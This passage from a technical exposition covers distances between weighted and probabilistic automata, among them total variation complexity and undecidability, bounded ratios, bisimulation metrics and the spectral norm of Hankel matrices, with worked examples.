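The clique automaton is highly ambiguous, and ambiguity also makes the relative entropy and the Hellinger distance hard to compute. But the total variation distance is hard to compute even without ambiguity. *Total Variation Distance for Product Distributions is #P-Complete* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues, 2024) shows this for sequences of n independent coin tosses in which each coin has its own bias. A deterministic automaton with n + 1 states can generate such a sequence, but computing the exact distance between the distributions of two such sequences is #P-complete, which means as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

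The proof again derives a count from a distance. Suppose three coins land heads with odds of 2, 3 and 6 to 1. The probability of an outcome is the product of the odds of the coins that land heads, divided by 84. Two outcomes have probability 6/84, because the product is 6 when only the third coin lands heads and when only the first two do. Counting the subsets with a given product in a list of numbers is #P-hard, so counting the outcomes with a given probability v is too.

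Let P be the distribution of these three tosses, and let v = 6/84 = 1/14. We compare P with three fair coins and add a fourth coin to each side. The fourth coin always lands heads after P, but lands heads with probability 4/7 after the fair coins. With the fair coins, any three results followed by heads therefore have probability 1/8 × 4/7 = v. The total variation distance is the sum of P(x) − v over the three-toss outcomes x with P(x) > v, which equals 4/7.

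We now add a fifth coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 after P and 0.4 after the fair coins. Outcomes with P(x) above or below v contribute as much to the distance as before. Each outcome with P(x) = v used to contribute nothing and now contributes 0.6v − 0.4v = 1/70. The distance rises from 4/7 to 3/5, an increase of 2/70, so two outcomes have P(x) = v. In general the fifth coin must be much closer to fair, but its bias can still be written with polynomially many digits.

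### Comparing the distance with a threshold

The distance is even harder to compute for automata that can generate arbitrarily long strings. Kiefer proved that no algorithm can decide, given two probabilistic automata and a rational number t, whether their total variation distance is greater than t. His result concerns automata that generate finite strings and have non-negative rational weights. At each state, the outgoing and final weights sum to one, and the automaton can eventually stop from every state.

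The proof starts from the undecidable question of whether a reactive automaton R accepts some string with probability above 1/2. If R reads k different letters, Kiefer builds two probabilistic automata, F and G, as follows.

- F emits each letter with probability 1/(2k) at every step. With probability 1/4 each, it instead emits a plus sign or a blank, and stops.
- G emits letters with the same probabilities but also runs R on them. With probability 1/2 it ends the string, with a plus sign if R is in an accepting state and a minus sign otherwise.

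For a string w of n letters, F gives "w plus" the probability (1/(2k))ⁿ × 1/4, and G gives it (1/(2k))ⁿ × R(w)/2. F's probability is therefore at least as large as G's exactly when R(w) is at most 1/2.

Let L be the set of all strings that end with a plus sign or a blank. F always generates a string in L, and G does so with a probability g that we can compute from linear equations. If R never accepts a string with probability above 1/2, then L is the set on which F and G differ most, and their distance is exactly 1 − g. But if R accepts some string w with probability above 1/2, we can increase the difference by removing w followed by a plus sign from L, so the distance is greater than 1 − g. Deciding whether the distance is greater than 1 − g would therefore decide whether R accepts any string with probability above 1/2.

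Cortes and colleagues had conjectured that computing the Lp distance is undecidable for all odd p, and Kiefer describes his theorem as proving one interpretation of this conjecture for L1. The same F and G also work for the other odd values of p. For each string in L, we raise F's value minus G's to the p-th power, and for each string that ends with a minus sign, we raise G's value to the p-th power. We can compute the sum of all these powers by running copies of the automata together. If R(w) is never above 1/2, this sum equals the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute differences. Otherwise it is smaller, because some of its terms are negative.

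It is easy to decide whether the distance is exactly 0 or exactly 1. It is 0 exactly when the automata are equivalent, and 1 exactly when no string has positive probability under both, which we can check on the product automaton. How to decide whether the distance is 1 is less obvious for automata that never stop. For example, a fair coin and a biased one can both produce any finite sequence of tosses, but their distance is 1 because an observer who watches forever can tell them apart. Chen and Kiefer (2014), in *On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether the distance is 1 for such automata.

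Kiefer left open whether one can decide if the distance is at least t, as opposed to greater than t. Even for deterministic automata, that question is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a given number, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm. The distance can also be irrational, so an algorithm cannot always write it as a fraction.

### Approximating the distance by listing strings

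Although we cannot always compare the distance with a threshold, we can compute it to any accuracy. This holds for any two consistent language models whose probabilities we can compute, whether automata or networks. We list the strings in order of length, adding up their probabilities under each model and the absolute differences between them, until the remaining strings have a total probability of at most a small η under each model. The remaining strings can add at most 2η to the L1 distance, because the difference between two probabilities is never larger than their sum. This gives the L1 distance to within 2η and the total variation distance to within η.

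For A and B, the absolute differences on the empty string, a and aa add up to about 0.245. The remaining strings have total probability 1/8 under A and 1/27 under B, so they add at most 0.162. The total variation distance is half the sum over all strings, so it lies between 0.123 and 0.204. If we include all strings of up to ten letters, the interval is less than 0.00025 wide.

Suppose we want to know whether the distance is greater than t. If the distance differs from t, the interval eventually excludes t and we have an answer. If it equals t, every interval contains t, and we never learn whether a longer list would exclude it. This problem arises for F and G when t = 1 − g, because their distance either equals t or exceeds it by an amount that may be tiny. For example, if R has a two-letter alphabet and the only string it accepts with probability above 1/2 is a 50-letter string with probability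 0.6, the distance exceeds t by about 4 × 10⁻³². No algorithm can compute in general how small a nonzero excess might be, because we could then approximate the distance closely enough to decide whether it exceeds t.

### How long approximation takes

Listing strings is slow because there are more than 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 letters or fewer over a two-letter alphabet, and the probability may be spread over nearly all of them. For acyclic automata, Kiefer gives a much faster method, which samples strings from both automata and attributes each one to the automaton that gives it the higher probability. The distance is one minus the sum of the error rates on the two automata's strings. About 120,000 strings from each automaton are enough to estimate the distance to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, regardless of how many states the automata have.

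Reducing the error of a sampled estimate by a factor of 10 takes 100 times as many samples, so sampling cannot give many digits of the distance. Kiefer proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute many digits either, even for acyclic automata, unless every #P problem can be solved in polynomial time. His reduction takes a nondeterministic finite automaton with s states and k letters and counts the strings of length n that it rejects. He builds two probabilistic automata whose distance is a known number plus this count divided by (ks)ⁿ. With two letters, ten states and strings of length 50, about 66 digits of the distance determine the count.

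If automata have cycles, their strings can also be extremely long. A stopping probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ takes only about 100 binary digits to write down, but an automaton that stops with this probability at each step generates about 2¹⁰⁰ letters on average. Kiefer nevertheless showed that polynomial memory is enough to approximate the distance to any given number of digits. His algorithm calculates a length beyond which the strings have negligible total probability. It then follows the random generation of a string letter by letter, without storing the string, and keeps rounded versions of the probabilities that the two automata assign to it. Rounding can make the algorithm misjudge which probability is larger, but only when the two are nearly equal, so the mistake hardly affects the distance.

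Sampling also cannot distinguish the distance from zero when the distance is much smaller than the sampling error. *Total Variation Distance Estimation through Domain Reduction* (Bhattacharyya, Cormode and colleagues, 2026) gives a randomised algorithm with a relative error, so an accuracy of 1% means 1% of the distance itself. The algorithm applies to mixtures of sequences of independent choices, and to weighted automata that read the leaves of a fixed tree. A string of n letters can be written as a tree in which each branching adds one letter, so the algorithm also covers probabilistic automata whose strings all have the same length.

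Bhattacharyya, Cormode and their co-authors use a method that resembles the basis method for equivalence, which keeps enough prefix vectors to tell whether every continuation has the value zero. The value of a continuation is a linear function of the prefix's vector, but estimating the L1 distance requires the sum of that function's absolute values over all prefixes. They therefore keep a small sample of prefixes and weight each one so that the weighted sum is close to the full sum for every linear function at once. They extend each retained prefix by every letter, reduce the enlarged set to a small sample again, and repeat until the strings are complete. The running time is polynomial in the length of the strings, the size of the models and 1/ε, where ε is the relative error.

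*On Deterministically Computing Total Variation Distance via Zonotope Compression* (Fu, 2026) gives a method for approximating the total variation distance between Markov chains of n steps, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The method uses no random numbers and bounds the relative error. It also handles mixtures of such chains, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of chains in the mixtures.

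Neither algorithm conflicts with Kiefer's results. Their running times are polynomial in 1/ε, which is 10⁶⁶ for an accuracy of 66 digits. They also work with strings of a fixed length, whereas the undecidability proof relies on strings of every length.

### The largest difference on one string

The L∞ distance can be computed exactly by listing strings, although Cortes and colleagues conjectured that it is undecidable as well. If two automata differ by more than some positive t on a string, at least one of them gives that string a probability greater than t. As in the earlier search for a string above a given probability, we therefore need to list strings only until the unlisted ones have a total probability below t under each automaton. The automata cannot differ by more than t on any later string, but any number of later strings can add to the L1 distance.

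To find the exact L∞ distance, we first run the equivalence test. If the automata differ, the test returns a string on which their values differ. We use the size of that difference as t, and the largest difference on the resulting list is the L∞ distance.

de la Higuera and Oncina (2011), in *Finding the Most Probable String and the Consensus String*, make this kind of search more efficient. They want to know whether an automaton generates some string with probability at least p. Such a string can only begin with prefixes that themselves have probability at least p, and there are at most 1/p of these for each length. The mean μ and standard deviation σ of the length also limit how far we need to look, because all strings longer than μ + σ/√p together have probability less than p. If μ and σ are both 10 and p is 0.01, we can stop at 110 letters and need to keep only about 11,000 prefixes.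 In their experiments on automata with four states and 12 letters, this search took 0.1 seconds, while a method based on sampling took 157.

We can use the same search for the L∞ distance by running it on both automata with p = t and comparing their values on every string it finds. This takes time polynomial in 1/t. That is consistent with the NP-hardness result because the probabilities in the clique automaton are exponentially small, which makes 1/t exponentially large. A most probable string can also be exponentially long. De la Higuera and Oncina show this by combining loops of different prime lengths, where each loop can stop only after a whole number of rounds. With loops of 2, 3, 5 and 7 states and a small enough stopping probability, the most probable string has 210 letters, since that is the shortest length at which all four loops can stop.

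### Bounded ratios

Two automata can have a small total variation distance and still give rare events probabilities that differ by a large factor. A generates a string of 20 or more letters with a probability of about one in a million, and B does so with a probability about 3,300 times smaller. This difference hardly affects the distance, but it matters to someone who uses B to estimate how often A generates long strings.

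In *The Big-O Problem*, Chistikov, Kiefer and colleagues (2020) therefore ask whether the ratio of two automata's values is bounded. If the automata compute f and g, this means that there is a constant c such that f(w) is at most c·g(w) for every string w. On aⁿ, B's value divided by A's is (4/3)(2/3)ⁿ, which is never more than 4/3. The inverse ratio is (3/4)(3/2)ⁿ, which grows without limit. The bound on strings also holds for sets of strings, so B never gives a set more than 4/3 times the probability that A gives it.

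The question applies directly to differential privacy, a standard for protecting secret information. Suppose an automaton models a system whose starting state is secret but whose output is public. The system is ε-differentially private if changing the starting state never multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by more than e^ε. Such an ε exists exactly when all the ratios are bounded.

As we saw, no algorithm can check the inequality for a given constant c. Chistikov and his co-authors proved that no algorithm can decide whether some constant works, either. Their proof again uses a reactive automaton R, which we can assume has two letters and rejects the empty string. One automaton, S, runs R and emits each letter with probability 1/4. With the remaining probability 1/2, S emits "accept" and restarts R if R is in an accepting state, and otherwise emits "reject" and stops. The other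 automaton, U, does not depend on R. It emits the two letters, "accept" and "reject" with probability 1/4 each, and stops after "reject".

On the string that repeats w followed by "accept" i times and ends with "reject", the ratio of S's value to U's is 2 × (2R(w))ⁱ. If R(w) is 0.6, the ratio is about 18,000 after 50 repetitions and grows without bound. If R never accepts with probability above 1/2, the ratio never exceeds 2 on any string. Deciding whether the ratio is bounded would therefore answer the undecidable question about R.

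Unlike the total variation distance, the smallest constant c cannot be approximated. By mixing S and U in different proportions, Chistikov and his co-authors obtain two automata for which c is always finite and is either at most 2 or greater than 49, but no algorithm can tell which. Listing strings does not help, because a very improbable string can have the largest ratio.

The problem becomes decidable for several kinds of automata. If both automata are unambiguous, we can follow a string's two paths together on the product automaton, where each step multiplies the ratio by a fixed number. Provided g is positive wherever f is, the ratio is unbounded exactly when some usable cycle multiplies it by more than 1. We can check this in polynomial time. The loops of A and B multiply the ratio of A to B by 3/2, so that ratio is unbounded.

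Over a one-letter alphabet, the problem is coNP-complete even for ambiguous automata. Solving it requires comparing how fast the values shrink, including factors that grow more slowly than an exponential. For example, the two-state automaton from the first section gives aⁿ the probability n/2ⁿ⁺¹. Its probabilities shrink at the same exponential rate as A's, but they are n times as large, so the ratio is unbounded.

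Chistikov and colleagues also give algorithms for finitely ambiguous automata, and for automata whose strings all consist of repetitions of certain fixed words in a fixed order. These algorithms have to determine whether two ratios of logarithms are equal. To prove that this is always possible, they assume Schanuel's conjecture, which is unproved, from number theory.

*The boundedness and zero isolation problems for weighted automata over nonnegative rationals* (2022) studies a version of the problem in which the automata need not define distributions and one of the two functions is a positive constant. If g is constant, the question is whether f has an upper bound. If f is constant, the question is whether g stays above some positive number. The paper leaves open whether this second question is decidable when the number of accepting paths grows polynomially with the length of the string.

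## How does a bisimulation distance compare two automata?

A bisimulation distance compares two automata by measuring how much the future behaviour of their states differs. The idea comes from the theory of concurrent programs, where two states are bisimilar if every step from either one can be matched by a step with the same label from the other, and the two matching steps lead to states that are also bisimilar.

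### States as vectors

Boreale (2009), in *Weighted bisimulation in linear algebraic form*, adapts this idea to weighted automata by treating states as vectors. In a two-state automaton, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the states themselves, and (1/2, 1/2) is an equal mixture of them. From a vector v, a string w has the value vM(w)β, as if v were the initial vector. A linear bisimulation is a linear space W of vectors with two properties:

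- vβ = 0 for every v in W.
- vM(x) is in W for every v in W and every symbol x.

Two vectors are bisimilar if their difference lies in such a space W. The first property means that they give the empty string the same value. The second keeps their difference in W after each further symbol, so they give every other string the same value too. Conversely, the vectors that give every string the value zero form a linear bisimulation that contains all the others. Two vectors are therefore bisimilar exactly when they give every string the same value.

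In C, the difference between the two states is (1, −1). Its product with β is 0, and reading a turns it into (0, 0), so the states are bisimilar. A is the result of merging them. Negative weights can also make transitions cancel. In Boreale's example, one state has transitions of weight 1 and −1 to two bisimilar states, so every non-empty string has the value 0 from the first state.

Boreale finds the largest linear bisimulation using the backward pass of minimisation. The bisimulation consists of the vectors whose product with each of the resulting columns is zero.

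An older definition for probabilistic systems, by Larsen and Skou, relates single states but not mixtures of states. Boreale compares it with linear bisimulation on two machines that read a, then b, and then either c or d. The first machine chooses at random between c and d while reading b, and the second makes the same choice while reading a. Both give abc and abd probability 1/2. Larsen and Skou's definition separates the machines because after a, the first can still continue either way and the second cannot. Linear bisimulation relates the first machine's state after a to an equal mixture of the second machine's two possible states, so it ignores when the choice is made, which cannot be detected from the strings.

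### From bisimilar states to a distance

Like equivalence, bisimilarity is a yes-or-no matter, and a tiny change to one weight can destroy it. Balle, Gourdeau and Panangaden (2018), in *Bisimulation Metrics for Weighted Automata*, turn it into a number. They look for a function s that gives every vector v a size and satisfies

s(v) = |vβ| + γ max s(vM(x)),

where the maximum is over all symbols x and γ is a positive number, the discount factor. The first term is the size of the value on the empty string, and the second is the discounted size of whatever can follow one more symbol. The function s is a seminorm: doubling a vector doubles its size, and the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes. Unlike a norm, it can be zero for a nonzero vector.

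The distance between two automata is s(α), where α is the initial vector of their difference automaton. Substituting the equation into itself again and again gives a formula without s. If the automata compute f and g, their distance is the largest value, over all infinite strings x₁x₂x₃…, of

|f(empty) − g(empty)| + γ|f(x₁) − g(x₁)| + γ²|f(x₁x₂) − g(x₁x₂)| + …

We can think of this as a game in which we choose the letters of a string one by one. After each letter, we multiply the difference between the two automata's values on the string so far by the current power of γ and add the result to our score. The distance is the highest score we can get.

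The formula also shows why the distance is zero exactly when the automata are equivalent. No term is negative, so a sum is zero only if every term is zero. Every finite string is the beginning of some infinite string, so its difference appears as a term in one of the sums.

### How large the discount factor can be

If γ is too large, the sum can be infinite. How large γ can be depends on the joint spectral radius ρ of the transition matrices, which is the largest factor per letter by which a long string can stretch a vector. Formally, ρ is the limit, as t grows, of the t-th root of the largest norm of M(w) over all strings w of length t. For a single matrix, ρ is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues.

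With several matrices, ρ can be larger than the spectral radius of any one of them. Suppose an automaton has only two transitions, one on a from the first state to the second and one on b back to the first, each with weight 0.9. Reading the same letter twice in a row gives zero, so the only eigenvalue of each matrix is 0. But the string abab… multiplies the weight by 0.9 at every letter, so ρ is 0.9.

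Balle and colleagues prove that the equation for s has exactly one solution whenever γ is less than 1/ρ. A theorem of Rota and Strang lets us choose a norm in which no letter's matrix stretches a vector by much more than a factor of ρ. With this norm, applying the right-hand side of the equation to two seminorms multiplies the distance between them by at most a fixed factor below 1. Repeating this step from any starting seminorm therefore converges to the same solution.

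The joint spectral radius of a difference automaton is the larger of the joint spectral radii of the two original automata. For probabilistic automata with non-negative weights, this radius is below 1 once we remove useless states, because for a word w of length t, no entry of M(w) can exceed the corresponding entry of the t-th power of the summed transition matrices. So γ = 1 is always allowed for such automata.

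### The distance between A and B

A and B have loop weights 1/2 and 1/3, so ρ is 1/2 and γ can be any positive number below 2. With only one letter, there is only one infinite string, so there is nothing to maximise over. With γ = 1, the distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all strings.

| String | Value under A | Value under B | Absolute difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| empty | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
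| a | 1/4 | 2/9 | 1/36 |
| aa | 1/8 | 2/27 | 11/216 |
| all non-empty strings together | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

A gives every non-empty string a higher probability than B does, so the differences on those strings add up to the difference between the two automata's total probabilities for them, 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Adding the 1/6 from the empty string gives an L1 distance of 1/3, which is twice the total variation distance.

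The distance between these two automata depends on the discount factor γ. It is 0.2 for γ = 0.5, 1 for γ = 1.5 and about 8.5 for γ = 1.9, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 2. A bisimulation distance therefore means little unless we know γ, and two distances are comparable only if they use the same γ.

### More than one letter

When the alphabet has several letters, the distance counts the differences along only one infinite string. For γ = 1 it lies between the largest difference on a single string and the L1 distance, and it can be far below the latter. Suppose one automaton chooses uniformly among the 20-letter strings over {a, b} that start with a, and the other among those that start with b. Any infinite string has only one 20-letter prefix, so the bisimulation distance is 1/2¹⁹, or about 0.000002. The total variation distance is 1, so the bisimulation distance understates the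 difference even more than the L2 distance, which is 0.002.

A larger γ can make up for this. If γ equals the number of letters k, the distance is at least the L1 distance. If each letter of the infinite string is chosen at random with probability 1/k, the string begins with any given n letters with probability 1/kⁿ, which cancels the factor kⁿ in the sum. The average total is therefore exactly the L1 distance, and the largest total cannot be below the average. In the 20-letter example, γ = 2 gives a distance of 2, which is the L1 distance. But the method requires ρ to be below 1/γ, which means below 1/k when γ = k. An automaton that can repeat a letter with probability 0.9 has a ρ of at least 0.9, so γ must stay below about 1.1.

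### What a small distance guarantees

Balle and colleagues prove that if the weights of a sequence of automata converge to those of a given automaton, the distance to that automaton converges to zero. A bound in their proof shows how a small change in the weights can have a large effect. For one-state automata with initial weight 1 that differ only in their loop weights, the bound is γ times the final weight times the difference between the loop weights, divided by (1 − γθ)², where θ is the larger loop weight. Earlier we compared automata with loop weights 0.999 and 0.9991 and final weight 0.001. With γ = 1, the bound for that pair is 0.123 and the true distance is 0.111. The loop weights differ by only 0.0001, but the bound is large because 1 − θ is 0.0009 and its square is in the denominator.

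The distance also limits how much the two automata's values can differ. On a string of n letters, two automata at distance d differ by at most d/γⁿ, because that string contributes only one term of the sum. If γ is at least 1, their values differ by at most d on every string, but if γ is below 1, the bound grows exponentially with the length of the string.

The paper also says that the uniform guarantee holds for automata whose transition matrices all have rows that sum to one. This cannot be right in general, because these matrices have ρ = 1, so γ must be below 1. Suppose one reactive automaton accepts every string with probability 1, while another leaves its accepting state with probability 1/1024 at each letter and never returns. For γ = 1/2 their distance is about 0.002, but the second automaton accepts a string of 10,000 letters with a probability below 0.0001.

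Balle and colleagues apply the bisimulation distance to spectral learning, which estimates a finite block of a Hankel matrix from data and factors it to obtain an automaton. Earlier analyses bounded the sum of the absolute differences between the learned and target automata's outputs on strings up to a fixed length. This sum can be zero for automata that differ only on longer strings, and the bounds become useless as the length grows. Balle and colleagues show that if the error in the estimated block is small, the bisimulation distance, which covers strings of every length, is at most a constant times that error.

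The bound requires a block large enough to determine the target automaton. The target must also be irreducible, meaning that the only spaces of vectors closed under all its transition matrices are the zero space and the whole space. The paper argues that this restriction is not severe, because irreducible sets of matrices are dense among all compact sets of matrices. But over a one-letter alphabet, the restriction excludes every automaton with three or more states, because a single real matrix always has a closed space of one or two dimensions. The target must also be a weighted automaton, so the bound does not cover an automaton learned from a network that no weighted automaton matches exactly.

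### Can the distance be computed?

No algorithm can decide, given an automaton, an allowed γ and a threshold, whether s(α) is above the threshold. Since s(α) is the automaton's distance from one that gives every string the value 0, the same holds for distances between automata.

The proof uses a planning problem in which an agent collects rewards while moving at random between states it cannot observe, with probabilities that depend on its actions. Because the agent sees nothing, its plan is an infinite sequence of actions. Madani, Hanks and Condon had proved that no algorithm can decide whether some plan has an expected discounted reward above a given number. Balle and colleagues treat each action as a letter, the probabilities of the moves as transition weights and the rewards as final weights. The rewards in this problem are never negative, so taking absolute values changes nothing, and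 s(α) is the value of the best plan. The difficulty comes from having to find the largest value over infinitely many infinite strings.

We can approximate the distance of Balle and colleagues to any accuracy. They conclude that it is not computable in general, but their theorem rules out only comparing it exactly with a threshold. *Convex Language Semantics for Nondeterministic Probabilistic Automata* (2018) also approximates a related distance to any accuracy. This distance replaces the worst infinite string with an average over all strings of each length. It cannot be computed exactly for the paper's automata, which combine random and nondeterministic choices, but the approximation works because discounting makes the contribution of long strings negligible.

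The bisimulation distance can also be approximated by ignoring long strings. The values of two reactive automata are probabilities, so they differ by at most 1 on any string. With γ = 0.9, the terms for strings of more than 65 letters therefore add up to less than 0.01. But checking all the remaining strings is impractical, since a two-letter alphabet has about 4 × 10¹⁹ strings of 65 letters alone. Balle and colleagues left better approximation algorithms to future work and expected methods from nonlinear optimisation to help.

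It can also be hard to tell whether a given γ is allowed. No algorithm can decide whether a joint spectral radius is at most 1, and *Growth of bilinear maps III* (2022) describes another undecidability proof that relies on this fact. But *Stability of Discrete time Switching Systems with Constrained Switching Sequences* describes methods that compute an upper bound within any chosen percentage of ρ in finite time. Increasingly close bounds eventually show whether γ is allowed, unless γ is exactly 1/ρ. Probabilistic automata with γ = 1 need no check, as we have seen.

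### Using it on a network

Balle, Gourdeau and Panangaden returned to the subject in a 2022 journal article, *Bisimulation metrics and norms for real-weighted automata*, listed in McGill University's *Selected Publications*. Lacroce and colleagues, who include Balle and Panangaden, cite both papers and judge such behavioural norms easier to interpret but harder to compute than the spectral norm of a Hankel matrix. They also prefer measures that extend to models other than automata.

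The equation for s does not extend to networks. In a weighted automaton, the difference between two vectors after reading a letter depends only on the letter and the difference before it. In a recurrent network, the new difference between two hidden vectors also depends on the vectors themselves, because the update is nonlinear. A network therefore has no transition matrices from which to compute ρ, and the bound based on the weights does not apply.

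However, the formula for the distance contains only the values of strings. With γ = 1, the distance is well defined for any two consistent language models, because the sum along one infinite string cannot exceed their L1 distance. We could approximate it by listing strings until little probability remains, as for the total variation distance. But the same list would also let us approximate the total variation distance, which bounds the error for every set of strings, not just for single strings.

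## What does the spectral norm of a Hankel matrix measure?

Any string function has a Hankel matrix, whatever kind of machine computes it, so we can compare two string functions by subtracting one Hankel matrix from the other and taking the spectral norm of the result, which is its largest singular value. For two probabilistic automata, this takes polynomial time to compute, as does the L2 distance. The spectral norm also has a theorem, which the L2 distance lacks, that gives a way to find the closest automaton with a given number of states, at least over a one-letter alphabet.

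### Stretching a vector

The largest singular value of a matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, where the length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The top left corner of the difference matrix for A and B is as follows.

| Prefix | Empty suffix | Suffix a | Suffix aa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| empty | −1/6 | 1/36 | 11/216 |
| a | 1/36 | 11/216 | 49/1296 |
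| aa | 11/216 | 49/1296 | 179/7776 |

Multiplying the matrix by a vector that assigns a weight to every suffix gives, for every prefix, a weighted sum of the differences on the strings that start with that prefix. These sums form another vector, and the spectral norm is the greatest length it can have when the vector of weights has length 1.

For A and B, the spectral norm is about 0.189. The weights that achieve this are 0.956 for the empty suffix, −0.055 for a, −0.205 for aa, and smaller negative numbers for longer suffixes. A gives the empty string a lower probability than B does and every other string a higher one, so the weights have different signs to make all the terms in the first row have the same sign.

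### Two small matrices

The Hankel matrix is infinite, but two small matrices are enough to find its norm. Take the difference automaton, with N states, initial vector α, transition matrices M(x) and final vector β. As we saw, its Hankel matrix is a product FB. The row of F for a prefix p is αM(p), and the column of B for a suffix s is M(s)β. The squares of the singular values of FB are the nonzero eigenvalues of BᵀFᵀFB, where ᵀ marks a transpose. Moving a factor from one end of a product to the other leaves the nonzero eigenvalues unchanged, so FᵀFBBᵀ has the same ones. This is the product of two N-by-N matrices:

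- P = FᵀF, the reachability Gramian, which adds up contributions from all prefixes.
- Q = BBᵀ, the observability Gramian, which does the same for suffixes.

The spectral norm is therefore the square root of the largest eigenvalue of PQ. Balle, Panangaden and Precup (2017), in *Singular Value Automata and Approximate Minimization*, show that the Gramians satisfy the equations

P = αᵀα + Σ M(x)ᵀ P M(x),

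Q = ββᵀ + Σ M(x) Q M(x)ᵀ,

where the sums run over all symbols x. In the first equation, the empty prefix contributes αᵀα. Every other prefix consists of a shorter one and a last symbol x, and reading x multiplies the shorter prefix's vector by M(x). The second equation works the same way, but removes the first symbol of each suffix.

The difference automaton for A and B has α = (1, −1), β = (1/2, 2/3), and a diagonal transition matrix with entries 1/2 and 1/3. Because the matrix is diagonal, each entry of P can be solved for separately. The top left entry satisfies y = 1 + y/4, which gives 4/3, and the top right entry satisfies y = −1 + y/6, which gives −6/5. P has the rows (4/3, −6/5) and (−6/5, 9/8), and Q has the rows (1/3, 2/5) and (2/5, 1/2). The eigenvalues of PQ are about 0.0358 and 0.0112, and the square root of the larger one is 0.189.

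The entries of Q are the three sums we computed for the L2 distance. In general, the squared L2 distance is αQαᵀ, which here equals 1/3 − 4/5 + 1/2 = 1/30. Solving for the Gramians therefore gives both the L2 distance and the spectral-norm distance.

### Conditions and cost

Balle and colleagues prove that, for two weighted automata, the spectral norm is finite exactly when the L2 distance is finite. Both are always finite for probabilistic automata. As with the L2 distance, we may have to minimise first, because superfluous states can make the Gramians infinite. With negative weights, the equations for P and Q can have several solutions even after minimisation. Each Gramian is then the smallest solution with no negative eigenvalues, which semidefinite programming can find. For two probabilistic automata with non-negative transition weights, removing useless states is enough to give each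 equation exactly one solution.

Lacroce and colleagues state that computing the norm takes time cubic in the number of states. This holds for any alphabet once we have the Gramians. With a one-letter alphabet, finding the Gramians also takes cubic time, because their equations are discrete Lyapunov equations, which control engineers have cubic algorithms to solve. With more letters, the equations for an automaton with N states form a linear system with N² unknowns, which takes about N⁶ operations to solve by plain elimination. The difference of two automata with 600 states each has 1,200 states, so solving its system would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations.

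It is often better to start with P = 0 and substitute repeatedly into the right-hand side. Each round takes cubic time and extends the sum to prefixes one letter longer. For A and B, the remaining error falls by at least a factor of four each round.

### Between the L2 and L1 distances

The spectral norm is never smaller than the L2 distance. The column for the empty suffix contains the difference between the two functions on every string, so its length is the L2 distance. Multiplying the matrix by the vector with weight 1 on the empty suffix and 0 elsewhere gives this column. That vector has length 1, and the spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, so the norm is at least the L2 distance. For A and B, the spectral norm is 0.189 and the L2 distance is 0.183. The difference on any single string is at most the L2 distance, so the spectral norm also bounds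 the error on every string.

The norm is at most the L1 distance, because the absolute values in any row or column sum to at most that distance, and a standard inequality then gives the same bound on the largest singular value. The norm is therefore finite for any two consistent language models, including networks. A second upper bound appears in a proof by Balle and colleagues. The squared norm is at most the sum of all squared entries in the matrix. A string of n letters can be split into a prefix and a suffix in n + 1 ways, so its squared difference appears n + 1 times in that sum. For A and B, this gives a bound of 13/60, or about 0.217.

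The norm can equal the L2 distance despite these repeated entries. If two functions differ on only one string, that string's n + 1 entries all lie in different rows and different columns. The matrix then cannot stretch any vector by more than the size of that one difference, so the norm equals the L2 distance.

The spectral norm, like the L2 distance, can be small when the total variation distance is large. In the earlier example, one automaton generates the 20-letter strings starting with a, all with equal probability, and the other does the same for those starting with b. In the Hankel matrix of their difference, the nonzero entries for prefixes of k letters all have absolute value 1/2¹⁹ and form a block with 2ᵏ rows and 2²⁰⁻ᵏ columns. Every block has rank 1, so its only nonzero singular value is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is 1/512. Blocks for different k share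 no rows or columns, so the spectral norm of the whole matrix is also 1/512. This equals the L2 distance, but the total variation distance is as large as possible because the automata have no string in common.

### Why cutting off a decomposition fails

The spectral norm has an advantage when we want a smaller automaton. In approximate minimisation, we look for the k-state automaton closest to a given n-state automaton, where k < n. This is useful in spectral learning, where an automaton that fits the training data exactly tends to be too large and to generalise poorly. A smaller automaton is also faster to evaluate on millions of strings.

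The smallest number of states is the rank of the Hankel matrix, so we want a matrix of rank k as close as possible to the original. For ordinary matrices, we can solve this problem with the singular value decomposition, which expresses a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices whose norms are the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₙ. By the Eckart–Young theorem, keeping the first k terms gives an error of σₖ₊₁, the smallest possible for a matrix of rank k.

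But the shortened sum need not be a Hankel matrix. The even mixture of A and B, which runs each with probability 1/2, has two states and gives aⁿ the probability (1/4)(1/2)ⁿ + (1/3)(1/3)ⁿ. The singular values of its Hankel matrix are about 0.7012 and 0.0071. If we keep only the first term, the entry for the empty prefix and the suffix aa is 0.1010, while the entry for the prefix a and the suffix a is 0.0970. Both should equal the value of the string aa, which is 0.0995 in the mixture. A matrix that gives one string two values is not the Hankel matrix of any string function, and therefore not of any automaton. Averaging the conflicting entries would fix this, but it generally raises the rank again.

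### The theorem of Adamyan, Arov and Krein

Over a one-letter alphabet, requiring the approximation to be a Hankel matrix does not increase the minimum error. Vadim Adamyan, Damir Arov and Mark Krein proved in 1971 that there is a unique Hankel matrix of rank k whose distance from the original is σₖ₊₁. The best one-state approximation of the mixture therefore has an error of about 0.007.

The proof also shows how to build it. We first turn the string function f into a function of a complex variable z, by adding up f(aⁿ)/zⁿ⁺¹ over all n. For the mixture this gives

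(1/4)/(z − 1/2) + (1/3)/(z − 1/3).

This function has poles, points where it becomes infinite, at 1/2 and 1/3, the loop weights of A and B. Leopold Kronecker showed in 1881 that the rank of a Hankel matrix equals the number of poles its function has inside the unit circle, so a one-state approximation needs a function with a single pole there.

To find that pole, we take the singular vector for σ₂ and use its entries as the coefficients of a power series in z. For the mixture, these entries are proportional to (1/2)ⁿ − 1.087(1/3)ⁿ. The series has one zero inside the unit circle, at z ≈ 0.415, and this is the pole of the best approximation and therefore its loop weight. The construction also gives the remaining weight, and the resulting automaton assigns aⁿ the value 0.5803 × 0.4152ⁿ. A and B are each 0.095 from the mixture, about 13 times as far as this automaton.

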